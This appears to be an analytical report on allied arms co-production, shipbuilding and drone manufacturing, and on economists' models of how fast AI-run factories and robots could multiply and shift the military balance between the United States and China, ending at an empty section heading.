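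The agreement that Japan and the United States announced on 28 October 2026 covers only the final assembly and inspection of AMRAAM air-to-air missiles. Japan would still have to wait if American suppliers ran short of motors or microchips, as Taiwan's Institute for National Defence and Security Research, quoted in The Straits Times' *‘Operation Supercharge’*, points out. Talks took more than two years, partly because of Japan's export limits, and neither government has published the site or planned output, according to The Vanguard USA's *Japan agrees to assemble Raytheon AMRAAM missiles*. By April the two sides had also discussed making circuit cards in Japan, which would raise capacity more than final assembly if those cards were scarce.

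Even final assembly gives the allies a second site if an accident or attack closes the first, and it trains workers who could later make parts. Maintenance can help sooner. The United States has chosen Poland for Europe's first PAC-3 maintenance centre, according to hartpunkt's *Patriot-Flugkörper PAC-3* (2026). Inspecting missiles locally should return them to service faster, though the centre will not build any.

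Automation could make designs easier to share, since two plants with the same robots could run the same program. But *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* explains that American machine shops often cannot read one another's design files. Allies would therefore have to agree on file formats and test both production lines before a war.

### South Korean yards and the US Navy

Doshi writes that Japanese and South Korean shipbuilders are two to three times as productive as American ones. Under American law, however, the Navy cannot build warships abroad unless the president makes an exception, and it generally cannot use foreign yards to overhaul ships based in the United States.

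Korean firms have started with repairs to US Navy support ships. Hanwha Ocean overhauled the *Wally Schirra*, a supply ship, at Geoje between September 2024 and March 2025, and a few similar jobs followed in 2025. The Navy keeps the design, and the yard may need American parts and approvals, but the work gives the United States the use of docks and welders it did not have before. These repairs can do little to reduce the submarine backlog, because nuclear work requires specially qualified yards.

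Korean investment in American yards will take longer to produce anything. Hanwha bought a shipyard in Philadelphia for $100 million in December 2024, and the following August it announced a $5 billion plan to raise output from one or two ships a year to as many as 20. South Korea also promised $150 billion for American shipbuilding in a July 2025 trade deal. None of this had added noticeably to American output by the end of 2025. The Philadelphia yard took on a gas carrier that July, but Hanwha planned to do much of the building in Geoje, South Korea, and use Philadelphia for American certification, an arrangement that adds little capacity in the United States.

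The Philadelphia shipyard also has to find skilled workers, as the Navy's yards do. Korean specialists could train them, but in September 2025 American immigration officers detained more than 300 South Koreans at a battery plant in Georgia, which gave Korean firms reason to hesitate before sending more workers. China imposed sanctions on five of Hanwha's American subsidiaries in October and suspended them for a year in November.

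### Buying shells together

European governments tried ordering arms together instead of sharing designs. In March 2023 the EU promised Ukraine a million artillery shells within a year, partly from national stocks and partly through joint purchases. Several European firms already made 155 mm shells, so production didn't depend on a licence from any one company. But governments argued over whether the money could go to factories outside Europe, which France opposed, and by December they had reportedly ordered only about 60,000 shells through the joint scheme. Ukraine had received about half of the million by the March 2024 deadline and got the rest around the end of that year.

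Joint orders could not end the shortage of explosives because the EU had only one large TNT producer, Nitro-Chem in Poland, which also supplied the United States. Building more shell-filling plants would have increased competition for the same TNT.

From early 2024, the Czech government looked for shells outside the EU and asked allies to pay for them. It says the effort delivered 1.5 million shells of various calibres that year. Buying finished shells was faster because sellers already had stocks or working factories, but it did less to expand Europe's own industry. Loidolt's missile cases suggest that joint purchasing raises output mainly when orders last long enough to justify new machines.

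### Ukrainian drones from foreign factories

Ukraine says it could build far more drones than it can afford. Moving some production abroad lets allied governments pay for factories on their own soil, out of reach of most Russian attacks. Großwald's *Auterion Airlogix Starts Series Production of Seth-X and Anubis Strike Drones* (2026) reports that a joint venture between Auterion, a drone software firm, and the Ukrainian manufacturer Airlogix began production near Munich in September 2026. The German-financed contract is worth about €300 million, by industry estimates.

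Another venture, Quantum Frontline Industries, planned to build 10,000 drones a year in Germany to a Ukrainian design. That is far fewer than the 4 to 5 million drones that Ukraine built in 2025, although many of those were smaller and simpler. Such a factory adds to total output if Germany pays for drones that nobody would otherwise have ordered. If Germany instead used money it would have spent in Ukraine, total output might fall, because wages are higher in Germany.

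Ukraine slowed these ventures by stopping most arms exports after the 2022 invasion and beginning to loosen its rules only in late 2025. Foreign plants, like those in Ukraine, also need motors, magnets and batteries, many of which come from China. They are farther from the soldiers who ask for changes, so a German plant may suit long-range drones better than FPV drones, which Ukrainian firms redesign within weeks.

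In 2025 Denmark agreed to host a plant where the Ukrainian missile maker Fire Point would produce solid rocket fuel, and suspended planning and environmental rules to speed construction. If the plant works, it would increase the supply of a scarce input, which building more assembly plants would not do.

### Whether allies would deliver in a war

Whoever controls a weapon's design can decide who gets a licence to build it. President Trump promised Ukraine a licence for Patriot missiles in July 2026, but analysts said production was years away (Bellini, 2026, *Ukraine gets a Patriot license from Trump*). By December the licence had reportedly stalled at the Pentagon (UA.News, *Ukraine has received all the PAC-3 missiles for the Patriot system*), and Defence Secretary Hegseth was reportedly holding up about 60 Patriot missiles that Washington had already agreed to send. American officials might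 reasonably put their own depleted stocks first, but a government that relied on American supplies would still be short of missiles.

France objects to spending European money on weapons whose design authority lies outside Europe. This position protects French firms, but the Ukrainian case also supports it on security grounds. Following it would delay production, since new European designs would take years and the GEM-T line is nearly ready.

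Doshi acknowledges that American tariffs on allies, threats to take territory from a NATO member and disputes over the Iran war have damaged alliances. He answers that alliances survived earlier quarrels, including the one over Iraq, and that allies still need American weapons and markets. He proposes starting with small projects such as a co-production line. The German and Japanese agreements of autumn 2026 partly support his view, because both governments signed them despite the disputes. But a plant takes years to open, so an ally has to trust later American administrations as well as the present one.

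In a war over Taiwan, factories in East Asia could supply nearby forces quickly but would be within range of Chinese missiles. Hanwha's Geoje yard is about 800 kilometres from Shanghai, closer than Alabuga is to Ukrainian positions. The Taiwanese institute warns that fighting could also cut a Japanese plant's energy supply and transport. Japan would need many of the missiles itself, and its current rules bar it from sending them directly to Taiwan. South Korea's government might also decide to stay out of the war, and even undamaged yards there might then stop repairing American ships.

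## How fast robots could build more robots

An ally needs years to open a missile plant and must then find people to run it. If robots could build factories and more robots, a state could expand its output without waiting for allies or workers, and a small lead might compound into a large one. No country has such robots yet, so every estimate of how fast they could multiply depends on assumptions about what they would cost, what they would need and how long they would last.

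### Robot production with people in charge

In April 2026 Denain and Rivière estimated how fast the world could raise robot output if ordinary engineers and workers still ran the factories. They imagined that robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027, which would make demand almost unlimited. The last three columns give the yearly rate they think production could reach three years later.

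| | Built in 2025 | Recent doubling time | Achievable by end of 2030 | Plausible if things go well | Very hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million | over 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months | 2–5 million | 8–15 million | over 20 million |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months | 100–200 million | 300–500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière also count 570,000 robotic arms, in a market that now doubles only every eight years. They warn against projecting the six-month doubling time for humanoids, because that growth starts from almost nothing and most buyers want humanoids for research or publicity.

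They compared growth before and after earlier shocks to judge how much sudden demand can speed up a factory system. A figure of 1.32 means each year's output was 1.32 times the previous year's. The final column divides the second figure by the first.

| Product | Growth before | Growth after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| American fighters, Second World War | 1.25 | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 | 4.47 | 1.7 |
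| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 | 1.91 | 1.4 |
| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1.0 | 4.65 | 4.7 |
| American and EU shells, war in Ukraine | about 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| FPV drones worldwide, war in Ukraine | 1.11 | 1.32 | 1.2 |

Denain and Rivière use a speed-up of 1.4 to 2.2 as a guide. A product that doubles every ten months grows about 2.3-fold a year, and a speed-up in that range would raise this to between 3.2- and 5.1-fold, or a doubling every five to seven months. The range excludes synthetic rubber, an industry that started near zero, and FPV drones, the only robots on the list and the product with the smallest speed-up.

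The averages also hide how growth changed over time. Soviet tank output rose almost ninefold in two years and then levelled off, so 1.91 understates the early growth. For shells, the average of 1.7 may instead overstate growth in some places or years. American output alone grew by only about 27 percent a year, so the average must reflect much faster growth in European factories or in the first year or two.

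Gearboxes are the tightest limit on humanoid robot production. A gearbox at each joint converts a small motor's fast, weak rotation into a slower, stronger one that can lift a heavy limb. The world makes about three million precision planetary gearboxes a year, which are used in load-bearing joints such as the thigh, and a simple humanoid needs six. Even if humanoid makers bought all of them, they could build at most 500,000 robots a year, about 30 times the 2025 figure. The supply of a second type of gearbox, common in elbows, limits production to the same number. Robots with dexterous hands could need three times as many gearboxes.

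Denain and Rivière expect gearbox output to quadruple by 2030 in ordinary conditions and think a demand shock might raise it 10- to 30-fold. But humanoids and four-legged robots need the same parts. Building 10 million humanoids and 15 million four-legged robots, the top of the range for each, would take about 120 million planetary gearboxes a year, 40 times present output, so the world could not do both at once. Drones use propellers instead of geared joints, which is one reason their numbers are so much higher.

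Labour in the final assembly plants is a smaller problem. Building ten million humanoids a year would take perhaps 40,000 to 120,000 operators, fewer than a large car company employs. The estimate relies on RoboFab, Agility's American robot factory, which aims to build 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will build 6,000, but it now builds only 150 to 500. If it never built more than 500, the world would need twelve times as much factory floor as they assume.

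### When robots begin to replace the workers

Denain and Rivière mostly set aside the possibility that robots would help to build robots. A physics-style model of robot numbers, by Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel (2026), in *When will androids outnumber humans?*, gives the condition under which this would matter:

feedback number = (r / d) × e^(K × a)

Here r is the number of new robots each working robot helps build in a year, d is the share of robots that wear out in a year, and a is the size of the robot stock. K measures whether robots become more or less productive as their numbers grow. The stock grows by itself if the feedback number is above 1, but if it is below 1, robots wear out faster than they replace themselves.

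Suppose robots last five years on average, so that a fifth wear out each year, and K is zero. The stock then grows only if each robot contributes more than a fifth of a new robot a year. Even above that threshold, growth can be slow. If each robot contributed 0.3, the stock would grow by 10 percent a year and take seven years to double. For the stock to double in one year, each robot would have to contribute about 0.9.

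Zaccone and colleagues illustrate the slow case. They start from a market forecast of a billion humanoids in 2050 and assume that robots add a net 4 percent a year from then on. Humanoids would then not outnumber people until about 2090. The 4 percent is illustrative, since nobody has measured how much robots contribute to building robots.

Davidson and Hadshar, of the research group Forethought, argue that the contribution could be far larger. They divide the industrial explosion, their name for growth that accelerates once automated factories build more automated factories, into three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers, for example through phones that watch their work and advise them in real time. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers, better-run firms and an influx of people from office jobs might together raise physical output about tenfold. In the second, robots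 take over the manual work and begin to reproduce the whole industrial system. In the third, microscopic machines build things atom by atom, or nearly so.

Population would still matter a great deal in the first stage, when AI directs human workers, and China has about 122 million people in manufacturing alone. The claim that factories replace people as the basis of strength would apply only from the second stage. For the last stage, Davidson and Hadshar treat days or weeks as the fastest that any machine population could double, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Nobody knows how to build machines that multiply that fast, and an arms race could be over long before anyone does.

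### Where the one-year estimate comes from

For the second stage, Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the stock of robots and factories would double in about a year. American manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and machines in 2022 to add $2.6 trillion of value (the note mistakenly gives both figures in billions, which doesn't affect the ratio). At that rate, the stock would take about two years to produce its own worth. Davidson and Hadshar then suppose that superhuman AI managers could make plants two to four times as productive, which would cut the time to a year or less. At least half of the estimated speed therefore depends on this productivity gain, for which there is little evidence.

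The other calculation starts from a single humanoid robot. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average worker's pace would do work worth $240,000 a year. If it cost $100,000 to build, it would pay for itself in five months. But a growing robot population would quickly need new factories, which cost much more than rented space in old ones, and this raises the estimate to between one and two years. Cheap AI engineers might halve that. Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on this method, and in one line of their appendix they give "a few years" as the likely initial doubling time.

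Neither method counts everything a factory depends on. The manufacturing figures leave out the mines and power stations that supply the plants, which would also have to double.

Learning curves would shorten the later doublings. If robots became twice as cheap to make, the same factories would make them twice as fast. Davidson and Hadshar think that the robot stock would double somewhere between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If D is that number and the first doubling takes a year, then:

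length of the nth doubling in years = 2^(−(n − 1) / D)

| Doublings before the growth rate doubles | Time to grow about a thousandfold |
|---|---|
| Growth rate never rises | 10 years |
| 5 | 5.8 years |
| 3 | 4.4 years |
| 1 | 2 years |

The table probably overstates the effect of learning. Humanoid makers start from 16,000 robots a year, so they could go through ten doublings and still be a modest industry. Steelmakers and power companies have been producing for more than a century, so they would have to produce an enormous amount to double their cumulative output, and they would learn correspondingly slowly. Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge that one kind of capital with a poor learning curve could hold back the rest.

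### Binder's calculation

Damon Binder, a physicist by training who works at the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, tries to account for the whole supply chain in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do the work people do at a competitive cost, and he argues that it could also run robots. He assumes no other new technology.

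Binder uses the American input-output tables for 2017, the latest detailed set, along with records of the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. Input-output tables record what each industry buys from every other. For aluminium smelting, they might show how much electricity, ore and machining went into a dollar's worth of aluminium. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to predict American steel demand in 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Military planners then used it to study how fast industry could mobilise against the Soviet Union.

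The principle is easiest to see in an economy with one good, a machine that makes more machines:

growth rate = yearly output / value of the machines − yearly wear
doubling time = ln 2 / growth rate

If machines worth $100 produce $90 of new machines a year and lose $10 a year to wear, the stock grows at a continuous rate of 0.8 a year and doubles in about 0.87 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.8). This assumes that new machines start building others at once, so after a year the stock is about 2.2 times its original size rather than 1.8 times.

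Growth is slower if the machines must also make their own steel. Suppose a machine can build one copy of itself a year if it has the steel, and making the steel for four copies takes another machine a year. Out of every five machines, four build and one makes steel, so annual output is 0.8 of the stock instead of 1.0. After 10 percent wear, the stock grows at 0.7 a year and doubles in about a year. A calculation that ignored steelmaking would give nine months.

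With 398 industries, the problem is to find the mix in which all of them can expand together as fast as possible, with none held up by a shortage of another's output. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate that rate, which economists call the von Neumann growth rate. Binder calculates it in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the first part of a 2026 series. In his central case it is 0.79 a year, so output doubles in a little under eleven months. This case assumes that robots cost $30,000 each, that plants run day and night with stops for maintenance, and that nobody consumes any of the output.

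In Binder's calculation, machinery makers would produce 17 percent of the fastest-growing economy's output, compared with 1 percent of today's, and construction would produce nearly 20 percent. Robots would make up only 1.4 percent of output, and data centres 0.5 percent.

The next table gives his results as he adds one difficulty after another. Each row includes those above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate a year | Doubling time |
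|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 0.8 years |
| Firms must buy robots and computers | 0.79 | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice as much capital | 0.70 | 1.0 year |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Consumption slows growth more than any physical obstacle in the table. A government at war could suppress consumption, as the Soviet government did in 1942, causing great hardship.

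The construction row assumes an average wait of six months between spending money on a building and using it. That would be right for a factory built in a year, since firms spend the money gradually. An average wait of two years would by itself cut the central rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

The tables cover the American economy. Binder finds similar rates for other rich countries, but China is not among them. He also assumes no foreign trade. The United States now imports magnets, explosives and many other goods, so to grow at this rate on its own it would first have to rebuild industries it has largely lost.

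### Ores, oil and solar panels

Binder finds that metal ores would hardly slow growth. Miners would have to dig poorer deposits, which might take two or three times as much equipment per tonne for copper and nickel, and about 50 percent more for iron. But mining is only about 1 percent of output, so together these increases would lower the growth rate by roughly 0.02.

Fuel is a more serious limit. Building a capital stock four times the present size would use up most of the remaining oil. If oil and gas required five times as much capital, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. An all-electric economy would grow at 0.45 with solar panels and batteries or at 0.50 with nuclear plants, even at the lower costs forecasters project for 2030.

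The table above makes only a rough allowance for that switch. Binder doubles the capital for mining and fossil fuels to cover both poorer ores and a costlier renewable grid, but that leaves the growth rate at 0.70 a year, well above the 0.45 for solar power. If delays and consumption cut the solar rate by the same proportions as in the table, it would fall to about 0.2, with a doubling time of more than three years. The solar case also assumes four-hour batteries, which would not power a factory through the night, although Binder's central case has factories running all night. Nuclear plants would provide power overnight, but they take years to build.

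A common objection is that solar panels must first repay the energy that went into making them. The payback time does set a ceiling:

highest growth rate of solar power = share of power spent on making panels / payback time in years

If a solar panel took a year to generate the energy used to make it, growth at 0.45 a year would require 45 percent of all solar power to go into making more panels. About 23 percent would be enough if it took six months, but two years would require 90 percent, leaving almost nothing for steel or machinery. This energy requirement would therefore slow growth without preventing it, as long as panels generated that energy in well under a year. Binder's figures already account for this energy to the extent that a panel's price covers it.

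The Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, has published the broader objection that the world does not have enough of the resources it now uses to produce 30 times as much GDP. Binder replies to such arguments that he measures physical output, not GDP, and that producers would change materials and methods long before they ran out. His reply hardly matters for an arms race, because two or three doublings would be enough to upset a military balance, and the shortages that worry sceptics would mostly come later.

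### Chips, leftover jobs and permits

Every robot also needs computing power to control it. Binder writes that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth much, but in his own table the growth rate falls from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, which would lengthen the doubling time from eleven months to a year and a half. Such high costs are worth considering because full-size humanoids still cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars. Estimates of the computing power that matches a human brain also span a factor of 10,000, so costs could be more than ten times the central figure.

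Chips could limit how fast robots build more robots, even if they make up a small share of the total cost. Only a few firms can carry out the hardest steps in making advanced chips, and the leading plants depend on machines from the Dutch company ASML. If ASML could not double its output in a year, the makers of advanced chips would have to wait for machines. Production of older, simpler chips would be easier to expand, and many drones and factory machines can use them. The speed of robot production therefore depends partly on how much computing a robot worker needs, which nobody knows yet.

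Some jobs may be hard to automate. Binder argues that if people still had to do one task in twenty, output could grow twentyfold before workers ran short, because everyone freed from other work could move to that task. The same arithmetic applies to Xiaomi's phone line, where the last few manual jobs matter most. But growth on that scale is possible only if the remaining tasks are spread evenly across the stages of production and displaced workers can learn them. If half the work at one essential stage stayed manual, that stage could only double its output per worker, and it would hold back every stage after it. The American shell programme had this problem when its filling plants were ready but production of steel shell bodies lagged.

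Binder also expects regulation to delay growth but not stop it. He argues that if a state banned automated factories, they would open in a neighboring state, and that a country that refused them would fall behind one that allowed them. Military rivalry strengthens this argument, and Denmark has already suspended planning rules for one rocket-fuel plant. But a ban may still hold for several years before it fails, which could be long enough to decide who leads an arms race.

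Binder's most important assumption is that AI can do all the work. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who reposted the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. That seems fair, because the tables show what machines could produce if they could do every job in the production chain. Robots at Mesquite could not reliably carry hot steel, which shows how far some factories are from that.

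### What a two-year lead is worth

Binder draws the military conclusion in one line: in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. A small country with automated industry could then outgun a populous one without it. The general rule also has to include where each side started:

leader's output / laggard's output = (leader's starting output / laggard's starting output) × 2^(lead / doubling time)

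The table applies it to a lead of two years. A figure below 1 means the country with the head start still produces less.

| Doubling time | Both start equal | Laggard starts with twice as much | Laggard starts with five times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 2 years | 2 | 1 | 0.4 |
| 4 years | 1.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

China has about five times as many industrial robots as the United States. If robots were the right measure of a starting point, the United States would need a lead of 2.3 years to overtake China if output doubled every year, or 4.6 years if it doubled every two years. A two-year lead would not be enough in either case. Robots are only a rough measure, because an economy also starts with power stations, machine tools and skilled people.

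The fourfold advantage would also take a long time to appear. Yearly doubling applies to an economy that already has the right mix of industries, and today's economies make too many consumer goods and too few machine tools. Binder modelled the transition with a simplified version of the tables and found that electricity generation, which is slow to expand because it needs so much equipment, would double in about four years and again in another two. Robot production would rise from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

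If two equal countries followed this path two years apart, and electricity then doubled every year, the leader would generate twice its original output after four years, while the laggard would generate between one and two times its own. After six years the leader would be at four times and the laggard at two. The ratio would not reach four to one until the eighth year, when the leader would be at sixteen times its starting level and the laggard at four. In a war in the first few years, the two would be much closer than Binder's rule suggests.

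Governments would also have to choose between weapons and growth, since a drone cannot build another drone. Take two equal economies that could each grow at 0.8 a year. For two years, one reinvests everything while the other spends half its output on weapons and reinvests the rest. At the end, the first has 2.2 times as much industry but no new weapons. If both then switched entirely to weapons, the first would need about seven months to match the other's arsenal. Until then, the country with fewer factories would be better armed, and its leaders would know that the advantage was about to disappear. A lead in industrial growth could therefore prompt an attack before it produced a larger arsenal. The attacker could target power stations instead of finding every robot plant, because power stations would already be the slowest thing to expand.

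Compounding growth in the number of robots would not shorten the government tests that new missile parts must pass, so it would raise the number of drones long before it raised the number of missiles as much.

### Could one country outgrow the rest?

With steady growth, a fourfold lead stays fourfold. Davidson considers whether it could keep widening in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He expects growth to accelerate after AGI, because more output would mean more robot workers, who would produce more output and better technology. A larger economy would then grow faster than a smaller one. He uses the curve

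output at time t = Y / (1 − k × Y × t)

where Y is starting output and k sets the speed. Suppose one country starts at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.05. After five years they would stand at 4 and 1.33, a ratio of three to one, and after eight years at 10 and 1.67, or six to one. Real growth would hit physical limits well before the curve shot up to infinity, as it does for the larger country in year ten.

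Davidson points out that trade weakens the argument. Countries that trade grow together, so the United States, with about a quarter of world output, could not outgrow a bloc made up of everyone else. A country or bloc would need more than half of world output to do that. The United States and its allies already have that much, and Davidson thinks an American lead in AI might raise the United States' own share above half. Cutting off trade would still hurt at first, since no country makes everything it needs.

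Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that technology spreads. Other countries can copy the leader's discoveries, hire its AI systems or take apart its robots. He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop that spread. American firms would be competing to sell abroad, so Washington would have to block sales that made the country richer. He thinks the most likely attempt would be for the United States and its allies to extend today's export controls on AI chips.

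Overtaking the rest of the world is much harder from a small start. In Davidson's example, a company that acquired $1 trillion of factories and machines would need nearly nine doublings to pass the roughly $400 trillion that the rest of the world owns. To do that in nine months, it would have to double its stock every month. Davidson doubted that machines could copy themselves that fast soon after AGI, but he later added a note that he now finds it more plausible.

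He also expects most manufacturing after AGI to happen outside the United States, even if the United States has a big lead in AI. Most of the world's factories and manual workers are elsewhere, and American AI would be most valuable directing them. A German firm might use an American system to make robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there. The same would hold for China if it could buy, copy or develop AI that was nearly as good.

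In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. One reason they might is that their governments could direct a larger share of output into new factories. Suppose a democracy had four times the automated industry of an authoritarian rival but reinvested only half of its output, while the rival reinvested everything. At a maximum growth rate of 0.8 a year, the rival would catch up in about three and a half years. Elected governments have also sharply restricted consumption in wartime, so the difference would be largest in a long rivalry short of war.

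The podcast also covers the idea that a country with an economy twice the size of its rival's could have the equivalent of a 30-year technological lead. The number presumably comes from the roughly 30 years that rich economies have taken to double. The comparison makes sense if the economy doubled through invention. But if it doubled by copying its existing factories, as in Binder's model, the country would have twice as many of the same weapons, and its engineers would know no more than before.

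## Manufacturing output compared with other measures of military potential

Political scientists usually compare states' military potential by GDP or by an index that combines several national totals. Most of these measures give little weight to factory output. China's potential today ranges from a tenth of America's to well above it, depending on the measure, and its lead is greatest on measures of manufacturing.

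### How the main measures work

The most widely used index is the Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), which comes from Correlates of War, a research project that collects data on conflicts. It averages a state's shares of six world totals:

CINC = (total population + urban population + iron and steel output + energy use + military personnel + military spending) / 6

Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, the newest edition, covers 1816 to 2022 and warns that its data vary greatly in quality. An earlier edition had a typing error that gave Russia 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of about one million. Correcting it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05.

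Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026) explains that the index counts only active regular troops, so reserves add nothing to a state's score. Robots add nothing either, so a state that replaced half its soldiers with machines would score lower unless the extra spending, steel and energy made up the difference.

GDP is the other common measure. Economists can convert it into dollars at market exchange rates or at purchasing power parity, which adjusts for the lower cost of goods and labour in China.

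Michael Beckley argues that both approaches flatter poor, populous countries, because most of what such countries produce goes on feeding, policing and governing their own people. Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, proposes to count only what is left over, which he approximates with a simple product:

net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per head = GDP² / population

ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, a scholars' discussion of Beckley's book, describes GDP per head as a proxy for efficiency, including military efficiency.

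Manufacturing value added is what factories earn from sales minus what they pay for materials and parts. It is the standard measure that best fits the claim that factories decide military strength.

### China and the United States on each measure

The GDP rows use IMF estimates for 2025, which are $30.6 trillion for the United States and $19.4 trillion for China at market exchange rates, or $41 trillion for China at purchasing power parity. China's population is about 4.1 times that of the United States. The military budgets are 2024 estimates from SIPRI, a Stockholm research institute. A ratio above 1 means China is ahead.

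| Measure | China ÷ United States |
|---|---|
| GDP × GDP per head, market rates | 0.10 |
| Military spending, market rates | 0.31 |
| GDP × GDP per head, purchasing power | 0.44 |
| GDP, market rates | 0.63 |
| Military spending, purchasing power | about 0.65 |
| GDP, purchasing power | 1.3 |
| CINC, 2007 scores | 1.4 |
| Warship tonnage built per year | 1.6 |
| Manufacturing value added | about 1.7 |
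| Manufacturing, UN projection for 2030 | 4.1 |
| Industrial robots in use, 2024 | 5.1 |

Some rows are rougher estimates than others. The military spending figure at purchasing power parity assumes that weapons and soldiers are cheaper in China by the same proportion as everything else. Soldiers probably are, but advanced engines and chips may not be. The CINC scores are old, and newer ones would probably put China further ahead, because its steel output has roughly doubled since 2007. The manufacturing figure comes from a report by Harvard's Belfer Center, which gives China a third of world manufacturing value added and the United States just under a fifth. The same report put China's economy 15 percent ahead of the American economy at purchasing power parity, a lead that has since grown to about a third.

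Population explains much of the spread. A larger population raises a country's CINC score directly, through two of the six items, and indirectly, through the number of soldiers. GDP has no population term, and Beckley's formula divides by population.

Beckley describes his measure as assets minus liabilities, but the formula only multiplies. Surplus domestic product, a measure that Anders, Fariss and Markowitz proposed in 2020, is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive, according to *The Balance of Power and War*, a chapter of an online textbook. If subsistence costs $1,000 a head, subtracting it barely changes the purchasing-power ratio of 1.3. To bring China down to Beckley's 0.44, upkeep would have to cost about $22,000 a person each year, or three-quarters of what China produces per head. Upkeep surely costs more than subsistence, since states must also pay for police, schools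 and pensions, but three-quarters still looks high for a government that could cut consumption in a war.

Value added also depends on prices. A $5,000 American drone counts ten times as much as a $500 Chinese drone that does the same job, so value added understates how many weapons a low-cost producer could build.

These differences also affect forecasts. Moyer, Meisel and Matthews (2022), in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China*, found 26 scenarios in which Chinese capabilities pass American ones before 2060, most often in the early 2040s. China was already ahead on CINC in 2007. Lind (2024), in *Back to Bipolarity*, argues that China's rise has already transformed the balance of power, whereas Beckley thinks the American lead is much larger than people assume.

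### The UN projection for 2030

The most quoted figure in the debate about factories is a projection by the United Nations Industrial Development Organization (UNIDO) that China will have 45 percent of world manufacturing in 2030, up from 6 percent in 2000. Noah Smith reports these numbers in Noahpinion, and *Recalibrating the Defense Industrial Base* adds that the projection gives the United States 11 percent. Smith writes that only Britain early in the Industrial Revolution and the United States just after the Second World War have ever been so dominant.

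The growth that this assumes is easiest to see by comparing China's manufacturing with everyone else's:

China relative to the rest of the world = share / (1 − share)

The ratio of China's manufacturing output to the rest of the world's was 0.06 in 2000. It would be 0.5 if China made a third of world output and 0.82 if China made 45 percent. If China reached a third in 2024, its manufacturing had grown about 9 percent a year faster than the rest of the world's since 2000, and it would have to keep up almost the same pace to reach the projected 45 percent by 2030. That would extend one of the fastest industrial expansions in history by six years. Tariffs and weak demand at home could slow this growth, because other countries would have to buy much of the extra output.

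The American figure is harder to explain. If American output stopped growing while world output rose by 3 percent a year, an American share of 18 percent in 2024 would fall to about 15 percent by 2030. Reaching 11 percent would require American output to shrink by about a quarter. UNIDO probably starts from a lower American share than the Belfer Center does, perhaps because it values output at different prices. The jump from 1.7 to 4.1 in the table therefore reflects a change of measure as well as forecast Chinese growth.

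Smith concludes that the entire world might not be able to defeat China in a long war of production. But even on UNIDO's figures, the rest of the world would make 55 percent of all goods. Those countries would have to act together to use that advantage. Smith argues more convincingly that most governments would rather concede than fight.

### How well the measures predicted past wars

Carroll and Kenkel (2019) found that the ratio of two states' CINC scores predicted the outcomes of militarized disputes, which range from threats of force to full wars, barely better than random guessing. They then trained machine-learning models on the same data, and the resulting measure did about ten times better than the ratio. The raw totals therefore contain useful information that the ratio loses. But many disputes end without a winner, and a measure of resources can hardly predict which government will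 back down in a minor dispute, such as one over a fishing boat.

Beckley reports that his measure predicted the outcomes of wars and disputes involving great powers over the past 200 years better than gross totals did. China's defeats by Britain in the nineteenth century are the clearest example, since China then had far more people and probably a larger economy. Pomeroy and Beckley continued the argument over his method in *Correspondence* (2019), published in the same journal.

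The eastern front is a harder case for Beckley. On Harrison's figures, the Soviet and German economies were of similar size in 1940, but the Soviet Union had more than twice as many people, so Beckley's formula would have rated it about half as strong as Germany. The Soviet Union won with the help of allies, and adding the American economy to its side would reverse the prediction. But the formula still would not have predicted the Soviet lead in arms production, and neither would a forecast based on steel or coal.

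The political scientist Stephen Biddle makes a broader objection in *Military Power* (2004). He found that since 1900 the side with more people, money or weapons had won only slightly more often than chance. He argues that the outcome of battles depends on whether armies use cover, spread out, coordinate infantry with artillery, and defend in depth. In July 1944 three British armoured divisions attacked near Caen with a large advantage in tanks, and a deep German defence stopped them within a few miles. But in March 1918 German troops with a modest advantage in numbers broke through British lines that had held for years.

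One reply to Biddle is that Germany lost both wars in which these battles were fought. Its army could not replace the men it had lost in the spring of 1918, while American troops were arriving in France every month. Biddle's evidence is strongest for single battles, whereas the claim about factories concerns wars long enough for both sides to replace their losses.

Another reply is that skill may depend on wealth. In earlier research, described by The Wilson Quarterly (2010), Beckley found that democracy and Western culture no longer explained differences in military power once he compared countries with the same GDP per head. If richer states train better armies, GDP per head already captures part of what Biddle measures, but not all of it, since armies from equally rich countries have fought very differently.

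Biddle's objection would weaken if a software update could replace basic training, as RethinkX expects. But someone would still have to write a good tactical program, and the enemy would adapt to it.

### What to count when machines do the fighting

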